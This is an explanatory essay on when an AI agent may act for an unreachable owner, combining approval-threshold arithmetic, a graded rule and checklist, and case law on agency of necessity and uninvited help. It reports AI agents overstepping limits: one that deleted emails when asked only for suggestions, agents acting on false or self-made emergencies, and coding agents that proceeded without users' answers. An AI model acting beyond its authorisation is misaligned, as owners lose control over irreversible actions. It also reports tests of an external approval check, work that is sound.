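When *B* and *C* are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the agent should do whatever the principal is more likely to want. The best-guess rule is therefore right when a wrong action would lose about as much as a right one would gain. Default-deny is equivalent to a threshold of 100% for every unauthorized action. The formula gives that threshold only if acting could gain nothing or a mistake would be infinitely bad.

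On the overnight server, buying storage for $40 prevents a $600 outage, so *B* is $560. Suppose the purchase is unwelcome only when the outage would have cost nothing, perhaps because the owner had planned to close the shop that day. An unwelcome purchase then wastes $40, so the threshold is 40 / 600, or 6.7%. Even if the owner would approve on only one night in ten, the agent would waste $40 on nine nights and save $560 on the tenth, leaving the owner $200 better off.

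The threshold depends heavily on what could go wrong. If the owner's contracts forbid storing customer data with that supplier, and sorting out a breach would cost $5,000, *C* is $5,040 and the threshold for the same purchase is 90%.

Deleting the backups saves $600, but if the owner needs them, it also loses $20,000, for a net loss of $19,400. Deleting therefore comes out ahead on average only if the probability that the owner doesn't need them is above 19,400 / 20,000, or 97%.

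### Comparing with the best reversible action

The 97% threshold is misleading because the agent can buy storage instead of deleting the backups or doing nothing. Compared with buying storage, deleting the backups saves $40 if the owner never needs them and loses $19,960 if the owner does. Deleting is therefore the better choice only if the agent is more than 99.8% sure that the owner won't need them.

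An agent that is 98% sure the owner doesn't need the backups would pass the first test and fail the second. Deleting them would lose $400 on average, which is less than the $600 lost in an outage but ten times the price of the storage. An agent should therefore compare a risky action with the best reversible one.

| Action | Compared with | *B* | *C* | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause uploads | Doing nothing | $530 | $30 | 5.4% |
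| Buy storage | Doing nothing | $560 | $40 | 6.7% |
| Buy storage | Pausing uploads | $30 | $10 | 25% |
| Delete backups | Doing nothing | $600 | $19,400 | 97% |
| Delete backups | Buying storage | $40 | $19,960 | 99.8% |

The same reasoning applies to the storage. If the agent pauses the uploads for $30, an owner who wants storage can still buy it at 7, but pays $70 in total instead of $40. An owner who doesn't want it pays only the $30. Buying storage at once therefore saves $30 if the owner wants it and costs an extra $10 if not, so the agent should buy if the chance that the owner wants it is above 25%. This assumes that the owner gets up on time. With a 10% chance that the owner oversleeps and the shop goes down, the threshold falls to about 10%.

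The agent can also look for a safer version of the risky action. Copying the backups to another machine before deleting them would make the deletion reversible. Moving them to a recycle bin on the same disk would also be reversible, but wouldn't free any space.

### Where the calculation can mislead

The agent's probabilities may be too high, but this hardly matters when the threshold is low. If the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the owner wants storage and the true figure is 60%, it should still buy the storage. When the threshold is high, a small error is expensive. An agent that is 99.9% sure about the backups expects to lose $20 on average by deleting them, so it would rather delete them than spend $40. If such judgments are right only 99% of the time, the average loss is $200.

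A designer can measure how often the agent is right and adjust its estimates, but this stops working for estimates near 100%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent is wrong less than once in 500 times, a tester would need about 1,500 similar decisions without a mistake. Few owners will have that much evidence about their own backups. If nobody can check whether an agent has reached a threshold, the agent should need explicit permission for the action.

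Some losses are also too large to average against savings. The $20,000 figure assumes the shop survives the loss of last year's orders. Suppose an action nearly always saves money but has a 0.1% chance each time of bankrupting the owner. An agent that takes it every week for ten years has about a 41% chance of bankrupting the owner, who can't use later savings to make up for that.

One answer is to set a fixed limit on the loss an agent may risk, regardless of the average outcome. A strict limit would be unworkable because almost any action, like inaction, has some remote chance of causing a disaster. The limit makes more sense for harms that someone can describe beforehand, such as deleting the only copy of a file or signing a long contract.

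Many copies of an agent can make the same mistake at once. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same agent, and each copy is correctly 99.9% sure that its owner doesn't need the backups. Deleting them saves the shops a total of $400,000 in storage. If the errors are independent, about ten owners lose $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total. But the 0.1% may be the chance that the shared model is wrong about how a popular program names its backups. Then there is a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 owners lose their orders on the same night, at a cost of $200 million, and otherwise nobody loses anything.

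The average loss is the same in both cases, so an owner who cares only about their own shop might not mind. But if every shop loses its data at once, insurers may be unable to pay and data-recovery firms unable to keep up. Also, if every copy relies on the same assumption, 10,000 successful deletions are closer to one successful test than to 10,000. A designer should treat all the copies' actions as one large decision, and could limit how many copies may take a risky step on the same night.

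Finally, the principal may want to be asked whatever the outcome. Emily, whose agent archived and deleted emails when she had asked only for suggestions, had reason to object even though it guessed correctly. The formula can include this as a cost. If acting without asking bothers the owner as much as losing an amount *D*, the agent loses *D* whether or not the action was otherwise welcome, and the threshold becomes

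p* = (C + D) / (B + C)

If *D* is $100, the threshold for buying storage rises from 6.7% to 23%. If *D* is $560, the threshold reaches 100%, so no estimate can exceed it.

The formula works for an owner who would merely be annoyed if the agent acted without asking, but not for one who has written "always ask me first", because it would let the agent disobey that instruction whenever it thought the consequences would be minor. An agent should treat an explicit requirement to ask as a limit on its options, and use the formula only to choose among the actions that remain.

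### A graded rule

A designer can build these corrections into a rule that sorts actions before the agent estimates anyone's approval. The rule uses four features of an action: whether the agent can undo it, how much harm it could do, whether it stays within the task, and whether it affects anyone besides the principal.

| Type of action | What the agent may do without an answer |
|---|---|
| **Hold:** the agent can undo it, it costs little compared with the loss it delays, it stays within the task, and it barely affects others | Take it and report it |
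| **Act within a limit:** the principal can cancel or reverse it, the total cost is within a limit set in advance, it stays within the task, and it barely affects others | Take it if no holding action will reliably last until the principal is available, and approval is likelier than the threshold |
| **Refuse:** nobody can undo it, or it could cost more than the limit, goes outside the task, or could seriously affect others | Don't take it without explicit permission, however likely approval seems |

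An action belongs in the "refuse" row if any one of its features puts it there. For example, an email warning 3,000 customers about an outage costs almost nothing, but the agent can't take it back and it affects people outside the shop. The agent needs to consider effects on others separately because *B* and *C* measure only the principal's gains and losses. The owner may not need an old backup that holds a customer's only copy of their wedding photos, but the owner's approval to delete it wouldn't make up for the customer's loss.

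On the overnight server, the agent may pause the uploads. But the pause lasts only until 7, exactly when the owner should wake, so the agent may reasonably consider it too unreliable. In that case, it can buy the storage if the owner has set a spending limit of $50. If the owner has set no limit, the agent pauses the uploads and relies on the owner waking on time. It must not delete the backups in either case.

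The rule sometimes costs more than the formula would. If the agent is 95% sure the owner wants the storage and certain the owner will be up at 7, buying it at once costs $40. Pausing the uploads and letting the owner decide costs $68 on average, so the owner pays $28 more to keep the decision.

The owner or designer has to set this rule beforehand, because an agent that adopted it for itself would be giving itself permission to spend money. (The law gives human agents some further powers in emergencies.) The agent also shouldn't decide which row an action belongs in. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that an organisation's policy should determine which actions are high-impact and label specific tools accordingly, since a model can misjudge an action or be talked into treating it as routine.

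They also tested a check that runs outside the agent just before each action, in which a separate model judges whether the user has approved it. Across the seven models, the check stopped 87.5 to 91% of unjustified actions and let through 75 to 92% of authorized ones. With the check, GPT-4o carried out 22 of 24 authorized actions, up from one under written instructions. With so few authorized cases, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the improvement is large. The check still missed about one unjustified action in ten, so an owner who can't risk losing the backups should also keep a copy that the agent can't reach.

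The graded rule costs the owner the most when every reversible option has failed. Suppose the storage supplier's website is down, the agent can't pause the uploads, and it is 99% sure that the owner doesn't need the backups. Deleting them would cost the owner $200 on average, and refusing will cost $600. Under the rule, the agent refuses and the shop goes down, which leaves the owner $400 worse off on average than if the agent had deleted the backups. An owner who would rather take that risk can leave a written instruction before going to bed to delete the backups if nothing else works.

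## Emergency powers of an agent who cannot reach the principal

The owner of the online shop went to bed without saying anything about buying storage. A human night manager could probably buy it anyway, because agency law gives human agents extra authority in an emergency. Only someone who already works for the principal gets this authority, and different rules cover a passer-by who steps in unasked.

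### When the instructions leave a gap

The best-known American version of the rule is section 47 of the Restatement of Agency, which appeared in the first edition (1933) and again in the second (1958). It lets an agent go beyond the usual limits if:

- an unforeseen situation arises after the principal has authorized the agent
- the authorization makes no provision for it
- it is impracticable for the agent to communicate with the principal
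- the agent reasonably believes that the step is necessary to prevent substantial loss to the principal, in the matters entrusted to the agent.

The rule applies "unless otherwise agreed", so a principal can exclude it.

In *De Pasquale v. Societa De M. S. Maria* (1934), a Supreme Court of Rhode Island case, the principal was a beneficial society. Its president sued four other officers in the society's name, and a judge forbade them to hold a meeting until the case was decided. The society couldn't make decisions without a meeting, so the officers had nobody to ask. They hired a lawyer, who later sued the society for his fee. The court quoted section 47 and upheld an award of $225.

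An emergency can even let an adviser make the decision. RACHEL's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency*, a textbook chapter, describes an American importer of French champagne. The importer's contract required it to tell the producer about any trademark infringement it noticed and recommend a response, but gave it no express power to sue. When Germany occupied France, the importer couldn't reach the producer, and a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York let it bring the lawsuit itself in *GH Mumm Champagne v. Eastern Wine Corporation* (1943). An AI agent that can recommend actions but needs permission to take them is in a similar position.

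The third Restatement has no separate emergency rule. Under section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an agent may do whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. An emergency is one circumstance that affects what is reasonable. This is more flexible than section 47. A driver delivering a package across the country may buy fuel without any emergency, and storage for a server move could be incidental in the same way. But section 2.02 is harder to turn into instructions for software because so much depends on the word "reasonably".

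### When an instruction no longer fits

Sometimes the principal's instructions cover the situation, but following them would cause a loss. The Indian Contract Act, on lawx.in, gives the example of a man in Calcutta who has orders to send provisions to Cuttack immediately. If they would spoil on the way, he may sell them in Calcutta. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *When agent may disobey instructions* (2013), an agent may disobey if this is "clearly for the interest" of the principal and there isn't enough time to communicate with the principal.

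Section 665 of the German Civil Code, translated in *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, allows an agent to depart from an instruction when the circumstances justify assuming that the principal would approve if they knew the facts. The agent must first notify the principal and wait for a decision, unless delay would be dangerous.

Suppose the owner has told the agent to buy storage only from one supplier. That supplier's website is down, and another supplier charges the same price. If the disk will fill next week, the agent has to write to the owner and wait, however sure it is of the answer. If the disk will fill in ten minutes, the agent may use the other supplier. The German rule lets the agent act because waiting is dangerous and the owner would probably approve, so there is no need to decide what the owner's silence means.

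Article 397 of the Swiss *Code of Obligations* (droit-bilingue.ch, 1911) is stricter. It lets an agent depart from instructions only if circumstances prevent the agent from getting permission and the agent can "safely assume" that the principal would have given it. An agent who departs from instructions without meeting these conditions must bear any resulting loss.

### Tomatoes, furs and wheat

English courts have interpreted emergency powers narrowly. Their name for them is agency of necessity.

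In *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920, reported in 1921), a railway was carrying tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London. According to LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law*, bad weather held up the ship for three days, and a strike at Weymouth then delayed the unloading. Some of the tomatoes had gone bad, so the railway sold the tomatoes locally without contacting the owner. The railway may well have been right that they wouldn't survive the trip to London. But the Court of Appeal held that it had no authority to sell and had to pay the owner damages, because it could have asked him when the ship reached Weymouth.

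In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), communication was impossible. A fur dealer in Bucharest had bought furs from a London firm, and the First World War cut him off before he could collect them. The firm sold the furs, and after the war he demanded them. The firm lost because it could have stored the furs, which would not spoil and were rising in value. The judge also found that it hadn't acted in good faith.

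*China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (House of Lords, decided in 1981 but usually cited as a 1982 case) began when the ship *Winson*, carrying wheat to India, ran onto a reef in the South China Sea. Salvors took about 15,400 tonnes of the wheat to Manila and paid to store it under cover, because it would have spoiled outside. They wrote to the wheat owner's lawyers, asking the owner to collect it, and got no answer. The owner argued that it didn't have to repay $110,982 of the storage costs, partly because the salvors could have contacted the owner at any time.

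The salvors won. Lord Diplock held that the impossibility of communicating with the owner matters when someone claims the power to commit the owner to a contract with a third party. The salvors had made the storage contracts in their own name and sought only reimbursement. Because they had a duty to look after the wheat, it was enough that the owner had failed to give instructions. In the UK Supreme Court's *Petroleo Brasileiro S.A. v E.N.E. Kos 1 Limited* (2012), Lord Sumption stressed that the salvors' case was about bailment, the law on holding other people's goods, not agency of necessity.

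The railway never asked for instructions. The salvors asked but got no reply. The fur dealers had no way to ask, but they had no good reason to sell.

### The ship's master and the telegraph

Agency of necessity developed around ships' masters. A master who ran out of money in a foreign port might wait months for a letter from the owners, so courts let him pledge the ship or sell cargo to finish the voyage. Vollans cites a case from 1840 in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*. A telegraph cable linked England and France in 1851, and a lasting one crossed the Atlantic in 1866, so a master in a connected port could often ask before acting.

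In 1873 the Privy Council upheld a shipmaster's decision to bring a cargo of petroleum back from Le Havre to London. The port was full of munitions and had banned flammable cargo, and the shippers hadn't arranged to collect theirs. But the court added that the master's authority "would not have arisen if he could have obtained instructions". Distance also justified some independence on land. In 1888 the Supreme Court of Missouri considered a man sent to fetch a particular doctor. The doctor was unavailable, so the man could either hire another or ride fourteen miles back for instructions. The court wrote that the usual limits on an agent's authority were "not of universal application". By 1920 a railway company could send a telegram from Weymouth, and a court expected it to.

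War sometimes cut masters off from cargo owners again. In February 1942 the *Mangola* was in Batavia, now Jakarta, with flour for Singapore, which had just fallen to Japan. The master wasn't allowed to use the ship's radio, and a naval officer told him, wrongly, that he couldn't send private messages from the port. He took the flour back to Australia without asking the flour's owner. The High Court of Australia still rejected the shipping company's claim to be paid for the return voyage in *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), because the master had sailed to save the ship and its cargo together, not to preserve the flour in particular.

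Vollans argues that the strict test of necessity now limits these powers more than better communication does. The fur and flour cases support this, since both claims failed although communication had broken down, but the tomato case does not.

An AI agent that emails a sleeping owner at 2 a.m. and never tries the phone hasn't done much better than the railway.

### Treating an unconscious patient

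Doctors have a similar power. In *Re F*, the House of Lords (1989) held that they may give necessary treatment to a patient who can't consent. Lord Goff compared this with agency of necessity and set two conditions. It must be impracticable to communicate with the patient, and the doctor must do what a reasonable person would do in the patient's best interests. If the patient will soon wake up, a surgeon should do no more than is reasonably required before then. For example, the surgeon may stop internal bleeding but should leave an old hernia until the patient can discuss it.

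Lord Goff also ruled out acting against the patient's known wishes, provided the patient was capable of forming them rationally. In *Malette v Shulman*, an Ontario case from 1990, Georgette Malette was unconscious after a car accident and carried a card refusing blood transfusions under any circumstances. A doctor who knew about the card gave her blood. The court awarded her $20,000, even though the transfusion may well have saved her life.

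The emergency exception to consent exists because an unconscious patient can't say yes or no. It didn't apply to Malette, even though the emergency was real, because she had refused in advance.

Whether an agent may disobey an instruction in an emergency depends on whether the principal had that situation in mind. Whoever ordered the provisions sent to Cuttack probably wasn't thinking about them spoiling, whereas Malette wrote her card for exactly the kind of emergency that occurred. "Never delete the backups, even if the disk fills" is a refusal like hers. "Never delete the backups" is less clear, but an agent should treat it as a refusal too, because the owner can't reverse a mistaken deletion.

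### A checklist for an AI agent

These rules suggest seven questions for an agent to answer before it uses emergency powers. As with the graded rule, the owner or designer has to adopt the checklist beforehand.

| Question | On the overnight server |
|---|---|
| Has the owner already refused this step? | Not as far as the agent knows. If so, it stops here. |
| Do the instructions leave the situation open? | Yes. They cover the move but not a full disk. |
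| Will there be a substantial loss before the owner can decide? | Yes, if $600 is substantial for this shop. |
| Has the agent tried every channel and stand-in likely to answer in time? | Only once it has phoned the owner and anyone else entitled to decide. |
| Is the step for the owner's benefit? | Yes, if it keeps the shop open. No, if it only helps the agent finish the move on schedule. |
| Is it the smallest step that will last until the owner can decide, and can the owner reverse it? | Pausing the uploads qualifies if the owner will be up by 7. Storage qualifies if the pause is too unreliable. Deleting the backups doesn't qualify. |
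| Will the agent report at once and stop when the emergency ends? | It must message the owner when it acts and leave later decisions to them. |

In *Rights Of Agent In Cases Of Emergency*, an old American handbook, Putney states that the extra authority an agent has in an emergency ends when the emergency does. Putney adds that using this authority can be a duty as well as a right.

Suppose the agent has phoned and texted, the text shows as delivered, and the owner still hasn't replied by 4:50. Pausing the uploads is ordinary care of something the owner has entrusted to the agent, like putting wheat under cover. Buying storage is a bigger step because it commits the owner to a contract with the supplier. The salvors could pay for storage themselves and claim the money back later, but the agent can only use the owner's card.

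The checklist is stricter than section 47 in one respect. If every reversible option has failed, a human night manager who is 99% sure that nobody needs the backups might reasonably believe that deleting them is necessary. Section 47 could then protect the manager even if someone turned out to need them. The checklist, like the graded rule, still forbids an AI agent from deleting them.

### Where the analogy is weak

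An agent that uses the checklist decides for itself whether there is an emergency. Human agents do this too, but they know that a court may later disagree and make them pay, as happened to the railway. An AI agent doesn't face that risk, and even a low error rate can lead it to act on many false emergencies. Suppose an emergency occurs on one night in 1,000, and the agent always recognises it but also mistakes 1% of ordinary nights for emergencies. In 100,000 nights, it would act on 100 real emergencies and 999 false ones, so about 91% of the emergencies it acted on would be false.

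An agent can also cause its own emergency. The disk may be filling because the agent is copying files onto it, in which case it should first stop copying. Or the agent may notice the problem at 2 a.m., do nothing until 4:55, and then have no time to ask the owner. Software outside the agent can guard against both by checking measurable facts, such as how full the disk is, what is filling it and when the agent first tried to reach the owner.

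The law also assumes the agent is a person. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) explains that an agent owes the principal loyalty and must interpret instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. A program can follow rules based on these duties, but nobody can sue it for breaking them. If it deletes the wrong files, the owner has to bear the loss or try to recover it from the program's supplier.

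Breaking the checklist wouldn't necessarily cancel the storage order either. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a program can form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed what it did. Vollans points out that a third party can't tell whether an agent really tried to get instructions, and can't rely on the agent's word. The storage supplier is in the same position, and probably won't ask whether the agent tried.

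The principal can also foresee many emergencies and plan for them. In a case before the Superior Court of Pennsylvania (1909), a railway company had already authorized its freight agent to sell perishable goods "to the best advantage" if the buyer refused them. When a load of fruit began to rot, he didn't need emergency powers to sell it. Someone who asks an AI agent to move a server can likewise foresee that a disk might fill up, and can tell the agent beforehand what to do.

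## Uninvited help and who pays for it

A night manager who buys storage without permission at least works for the shop, but a neighbour who calls a plumber after seeing water run out under the door of an empty house doesn't work for the owner. In countries whose law descends from Roman law, the owner usually has to pay the plumber's bill if the help was sensible. In England the neighbour may well have to pay it, and American law is somewhere in between.

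An AI agent is in the neighbour's position when it notices a problem outside its task, such as another team's failing job.

### The absent owner in Roman law

The Roman institution is negotiorum gestio, "the management of affairs". It grew out of an edict of the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil lawsuits. The jurists' opinions on it fill a title in the third book of the Digest, which the emperor Justinian published in 533. The jurist Ulpian thought the edict necessary because absent people could otherwise lose their property for lack of anyone to defend it.

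Gaius, another jurist, explained that the edict gave the owner and the helper claims against each other. The helper had to account for what he had done and pay for doing it badly. If he did it properly, the owner had to repay his expenses, even if the owner hadn't known about the help.

The help had to be useful when the helper began, but it didn't have to succeed. Someone who repaired a house could claim the cost even if the house later burned down. Proculus objected that the owner might have abandoned the house because it wasn't worth repairing. Celsus replied that a person who burdens an owner with unnecessary work hasn't managed the owner's affairs properly in the first place.

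The jurists were less generous to some helpers. Labeo held that someone who stepped in for his own profit could recover only the amount by which the owner was better off. Proculus thought that a helper who started a new kind of business for an absent owner might have to bear even accidental losses, while the owner kept any profit.

### The German rules

The German Civil Code sets out detailed modern rules for uninvited help in sections 677 to 687, titled *Agency without specific authorisation*. A helper must act as the owner's interests require, taking into account what the owner actually wants or would presumably want if asked. The helper must also notify the owner as soon as feasible and wait for a decision unless waiting is dangerous.

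Who pays depends mainly on whether the owner would have wanted anyone to step in:

- If stepping in matched the owner's interest and will, the helper can recover expenses, just as an agent with instructions could.
- If it didn't, the owner only has to give back any benefit received, under the rules on unjust enrichment. An owner who approves the help later owes the full expenses.
- If the helper should have realised that the owner didn't want it, the helper must pay for any resulting damage, even after doing the work carefully.

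Suppose a collector has told the neighbours never to let anyone into the house. One of them lets a plumber in to fix a dripping tap, and the plumber knocks over a vase. The neighbour has to pay for the vase, even if nobody could have chosen a better plumber.

The rules are milder when the helper is trying to protect the owner from imminent danger. The helper is then responsible only for deliberate harm and gross negligence, so a neighbour who scratches the floor while rushing to turn off the water doesn't have to pay for the damage.

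The owner's wishes don't count if the helper performs a neglected duty that the public interest requires someone to perform in time, or a neglected statutory duty to support a relative. For example, if a garden wall is about to fall onto the pavement and its owner refuses to act, a neighbour can prop it up and send the owner the bill.

### France and the European draft

The French rules begin at article 1301 of the Civil Code, which the French Ministry of Justice has published in English. They apply to someone who knowingly and usefully manages another person's affairs without that person's knowledge or opposition. The helper must take reasonable care and carry on until the owner or the owner's successor can take over. A neighbour who turns off the heating to stop a leak therefore can't leave the other pipes to freeze.

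In return, the owner must honour commitments that the helper made in the owner's interest, repay expenses with interest, and compensate the helper for any harm. If the helper also had an interest of their own, the two share the costs in proportion to their interests. Suppose the burst pipe threatens $8,000 of damage to the owner's flat and $2,000 to the helping neighbour's flat below. If a court measures their interests by those amounts, the neighbour pays $60 of a $300 plumber's bill and the owner pays $240.

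Book V of the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that European academics published in 2009, combines features of both systems. It isn't law anywhere, but it is unusually clear about when a helper may step in. The helper must act mainly to benefit the other person and have a reasonable ground for acting. A helper has no reasonable ground if they had a reasonable opportunity to find out what the other person wanted and didn't take it, or if they should know that the other person would object.

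The draft also lets professionals charge their usual fee if they step in as part of their work. It lets a helper make contracts in the owner's name if these can reasonably be expected to benefit the owner, a power the German sections don't contain. The draft allows a court to reduce what owners owe if the bill would be excessive.

### The common law's intermeddler

Hope, in *Officiousness* (1929), quotes the observation that the common law is less kind to voluntary intermeddlers than to almost anyone else. Lawyers use the term "officious intermeddler" for someone who confers an unrequested benefit without justification and so can't claim payment.

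The leading English case is *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1886. A man with one of several claims on a life insurance policy paid a premium to keep it from lapsing. He asked to be repaid from the proceeds ahead of a lender whose claim ranked above his, and the court refused. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that liabilities "are not to be forced upon people behind their backs", and that work done or money spent to preserve someone else's property doesn't, on its own, oblige the owner to repay anything.

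Rescue at sea was always an exception, and there are a few on land. According to legalguide.ie's *Necessary Assistance*, a guide to Irish law, agency of necessity may in some cases extend even to a stranger who saves another person's property. A stranger deciding whether to call a plumber can't safely count on this exception.

American law has broader exceptions. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment (2011), a summary of the law on giving back unjustified benefits, lists three in sections 20 to 22. Each applies only if the circumstances justify acting without a request.

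- Section 20 covers professional services needed to protect someone's life or health. The patient owes a reasonable charge.
- Section 21 covers effective action to protect someone's property or economic interests, if it is reasonable to assume that the owner would want it. The owner owes a reasonable charge or the amount of the loss avoided, whichever is less.
- Section 22 covers performing another person's duty, for example by supplying necessities to someone's dependants or removing an urgent danger to the public.

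The best-known medical case is the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Cotnam v. Wisdom* (1907). An accident threw A. M. Harrison from a street car and knocked him unconscious. A bystander called Dr Wisdom, who brought in a surgeon, Dr Abel. The doctors operated on Harrison's fractured skull, but he died without waking up. They then claimed $2,000 from his estate.

The estate argued that Harrison couldn't have agreed to anything. The court agreed but held that the estate still owed the doctors a reasonable fee. Quoting an earlier decision, it described such a contract as "a mythical creation of the law" that exists so that a court can enforce a fair claim. The estate also argued that the operation had done Harrison no good. The court answered that a surgeon who works with skill and care earns the fee whatever the result, which is close to the Roman rule about the house that burned down.

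The doctors nevertheless lost the $650 that a jury had awarded them. The jury had heard how rich Harrison was and that he was a bachelor whose money would go to nieces and nephews. Doctors commonly charged rich patients more, but an unconscious man couldn't have had that custom in mind. The court sent the case back because the fee should be the same whether the patient was "prince or pauper".

According to *Sundry Instances Of The Obligation*, from the old American treatise *The Law of Quasi Contracts*, the common law imposes no duty to pay non-professionals for emergency help, however heroic, so a passer-by who saves a life may get nothing.

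### The burst pipe in Germany and America

Suppose the neighbour pays a plumber $300 for a repair that seems likely to prevent $8,000 of damage. The table shows how the German and American rules would probably apply to some versions of this case.

| What happens | German law | American law |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the owner, and the repair works | The owner owes $300 | The owner owes $300 |
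| Nobody can reach the owner, and the house floods despite the plumber's careful work | The owner owes $300 | The owner owes nothing, because the help wasn't effective |
| The repair works, but it turns out that only a $100 rug was at risk | The owner owes $300 if calling the plumber was reasonable | The owner owes at most $100 |
| The neighbour had the owner's phone number and didn't call | The owner owes $300, less any loss from not being asked | The owner probably owes nothing |
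| The owner had told the neighbour to leave the pipe alone | The owner owes only for any benefit received, and the neighbour pays for any damage | The owner owes nothing |
| The neighbour carelessly cracks a basin while stopping the water | The neighbour pays only if grossly negligent | The neighbour probably pays |

The systems agree on the ordinary emergency, in which the owner is away and the repair works. They differ mainly over who bears the risk that a reasonable attempt fails. English law is further from the German rules, because under *Falcke* the neighbour would have to fall within an exception even when the repair works.

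### Rewarding help or preventing unchosen debts

The civil-law rules encourage people to look after each other's property by letting them recover the cost of sensible help. The common law starts from the owner's freedom to decide what to buy. An owner who would have fixed the pipe themselves for the price of a washer, or who can't afford $300 this month, has reason to resent a bill for a plumber they didn't choose.

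Landes and Posner (1978), in *Salvors, Finders, Good Samaritans, and Other Rescuers*, argue that much of this conflict disappears once we ask whether the helper could have made a deal with the owner. On this view, help is "officious" when the helper could easily have asked first. In one of their examples, roofers are patching a roof when a tree falls and makes a large hole in it. If the owner is visiting relatives and has left a phone number, the roofers should call before fixing the hole, and a court should refuse to make the owner pay if they don't. A claim for payment makes more sense if the owner is camping somewhere in Europe, because bargaining is then impractical.

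Landes and Posner favor paying rescuers the price they would charge in a competitive market. If rescuers had no right to payment, too few people would attempt costly rescues. If rescuers could keep everything they saved, owners would spend too much on avoiding accidents, and too many rescuers would go looking for victims.

That price depends on whether rescuers get paid when they fail. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a rescuer who gets paid only for successes needs a fee of

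c / p

to break even. A $300 attempt that works half the time needs a fee of $600. Under section 21, a neighbour who recovers $300 after a success and nothing after a failure gets back $150 on average, unless the court includes the risk of failure in a reasonable charge. The German rule avoids the problem by repaying $300 either way, but it makes owners pay for attempts that did them no good.

Landes and Posner add that people often help without any prospect of payment, especially when helping is easy and prevents a great loss, as in their example of a phone call that saves a life. In such cases, a right to payment would mostly produce legal bills.

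The common-law concern about debts people didn't choose seems stronger to me for AI agents than for neighbours. A house has only a few neighbours, and they have other things to do, but thousands of agents could notice the same badly configured database within an hour. If 200 of them each spent $30 dealing with it, and each operator could recover its expenses, the database's owner would owe $6,000 for a problem that one email might have solved.

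### A problem outside the agent's task

For example, an agent that prepares sales reports for a retailer's data team notices at 1 a.m. that the billing team's invoice job keeps crashing and restarting. Each restart appears to send the same 200 customers another copy of their bill. The agent has enough access to pause the job, or to fix its code and rerun it.

Neither team can sue the other for expenses or damage, because both belong to the same company. If the data team's agent spends $500 of computing time on the repair, the company has spent $500, and the teams can argue about whose budget it comes from. The legal rules are still a useful guide to when the agent should step in.

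The agent should first contact whoever is on call for the billing team. This is easy in most companies, so the agent would have no reasonable ground under the European draft for skipping it, and Landes and Posner would call a repair made without trying officious. The agent may also be wrong about what it sees, since the 200 customers could be test accounts and the billing team could be crashing the job on purpose to check that it recovers. If so, an agent that stepped in would be like the Roman who repaired a house that its owner had chosen to abandon.

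If nobody on the billing team answers, the agent should send its own principal the evidence and an estimate of how fast the damage is growing. Under the graded rule for choosing between refusing, holding and acting, it should go no further without permission, because the job is outside its task, even though customers may get more duplicate bills before morning. A human colleague on the data team might reasonably pause the job, but they would know roughly what the billing team does and that it could complain to their manager. If an agent were allowed to change any job it thought was broken, its task would in effect have no limits.

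The company can decide that pausing is worth the risk and permit it in advance, for instance when a job is contacting customers repeatedly and the job's on-call staff haven't answered for 15 minutes. An agent that pauses a job under this permission should keep watching it until the billing team takes over, like the French helper who has to carry on. If the agent returns to its sales reports instead, customers who haven't yet received their first bill may never get one.

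### Help between companies

The legal rules apply directly when the problem is another company's. Suppose the retailer's agent notices that a small supplier's order system is about to run out of space. It can't reach anyone there, so it buys $90 of storage and uses $12 of computing to move the orders. If a court treats the retailer as the helper, the retailer could recover $102 in Germany, provided the supplier would have wanted the storage. If the orders are worth only $70, an American court would award at most $70.

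If the supplier had posted a notice that it was closing the system that night, the retailer should have realised that the help was unwelcome. The retailer would then have no claim to its expenses as such, and in Germany it would also have to pay for any damage, such as orders that the agent scrambled while moving them. Entering another company's system without permission may also break the law on computer access.

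Companies that share systems can avoid most of this by agreeing in their contract what each company's agents may do and who pays. The rules on uninvited help would then not apply to anything the contract covers.

### Whether software can be the helper

Section 677 of the German Civil Code, like agency law, covers only "a person". A program can't own the $102 or owe the supplier damages. Under the Code, helpers who lack the capacity to make contracts, such as children, are liable only under the ordinary rules on wrongful damage and unjust enrichment. That rule doesn't really fit a program either, because a program, unlike a child, can't own property or be a party to a lawsuit.

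When a son under his father's legal power volunteered to manage a stranger's affairs, the Roman jurist Ulpian allowed a claim against the father as well as the son. The natural modern equivalent is to treat the company that runs the agent as the helper and the agent as its tool.

This identifies who could sue and who could pay, but not whether the retailer had the required intention. The European draft requires the helper to act mainly to benefit the other person, and the German rules exclude people who believe they are handling their own affairs. When the agent bought the storage at 1 a.m., nobody at the retailer was thinking about the supplier. A court might find that intention in a general instruction such as "fix problems you come across". It might instead hold that the retailer never decided to help anybody. The retailer could then still try to claim for whatever benefit the supplier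 received.

There is no settled answer on whether a company can recover the cost of its AI agent's uninvited help. Legal writing on AI agents in 2025 and 2026 seems to have given this question much less attention than the harm agents cause. The law firm Mallesons, for example, began a series on agentic AI in early 2026 by assessing new and increased risks, and planned further parts on governance and multi-agent systems.

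Until it has one, the retailer may be liable for harm its agent does without being repaid for help it gives. If the agent damages the supplier's orders, the supplier can claim that the retailer was negligent in letting the agent act on other people's systems, and the retailer can't defend itself by saying it never meant to help. That same lack of intention may prevent the retailer from recovering its $102 if the agent saves the orders. Emailing the supplier that its disk is nearly full costs almost nothing and leaves no expenses to recover.

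## How current agent products handle an unanswered question

Coding agents often ask questions that nobody answers, because people start a long job and then go to lunch or to bed. In 2026 three of these agents, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, carried on without waiting for their users' answers. Anthropic soon made this optional in Claude Code. Cursor's staff called it a bug and worked on a fix. At the end of July, OpenAI still had no setting to turn it off in Codex.

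### Sixty seconds to answer

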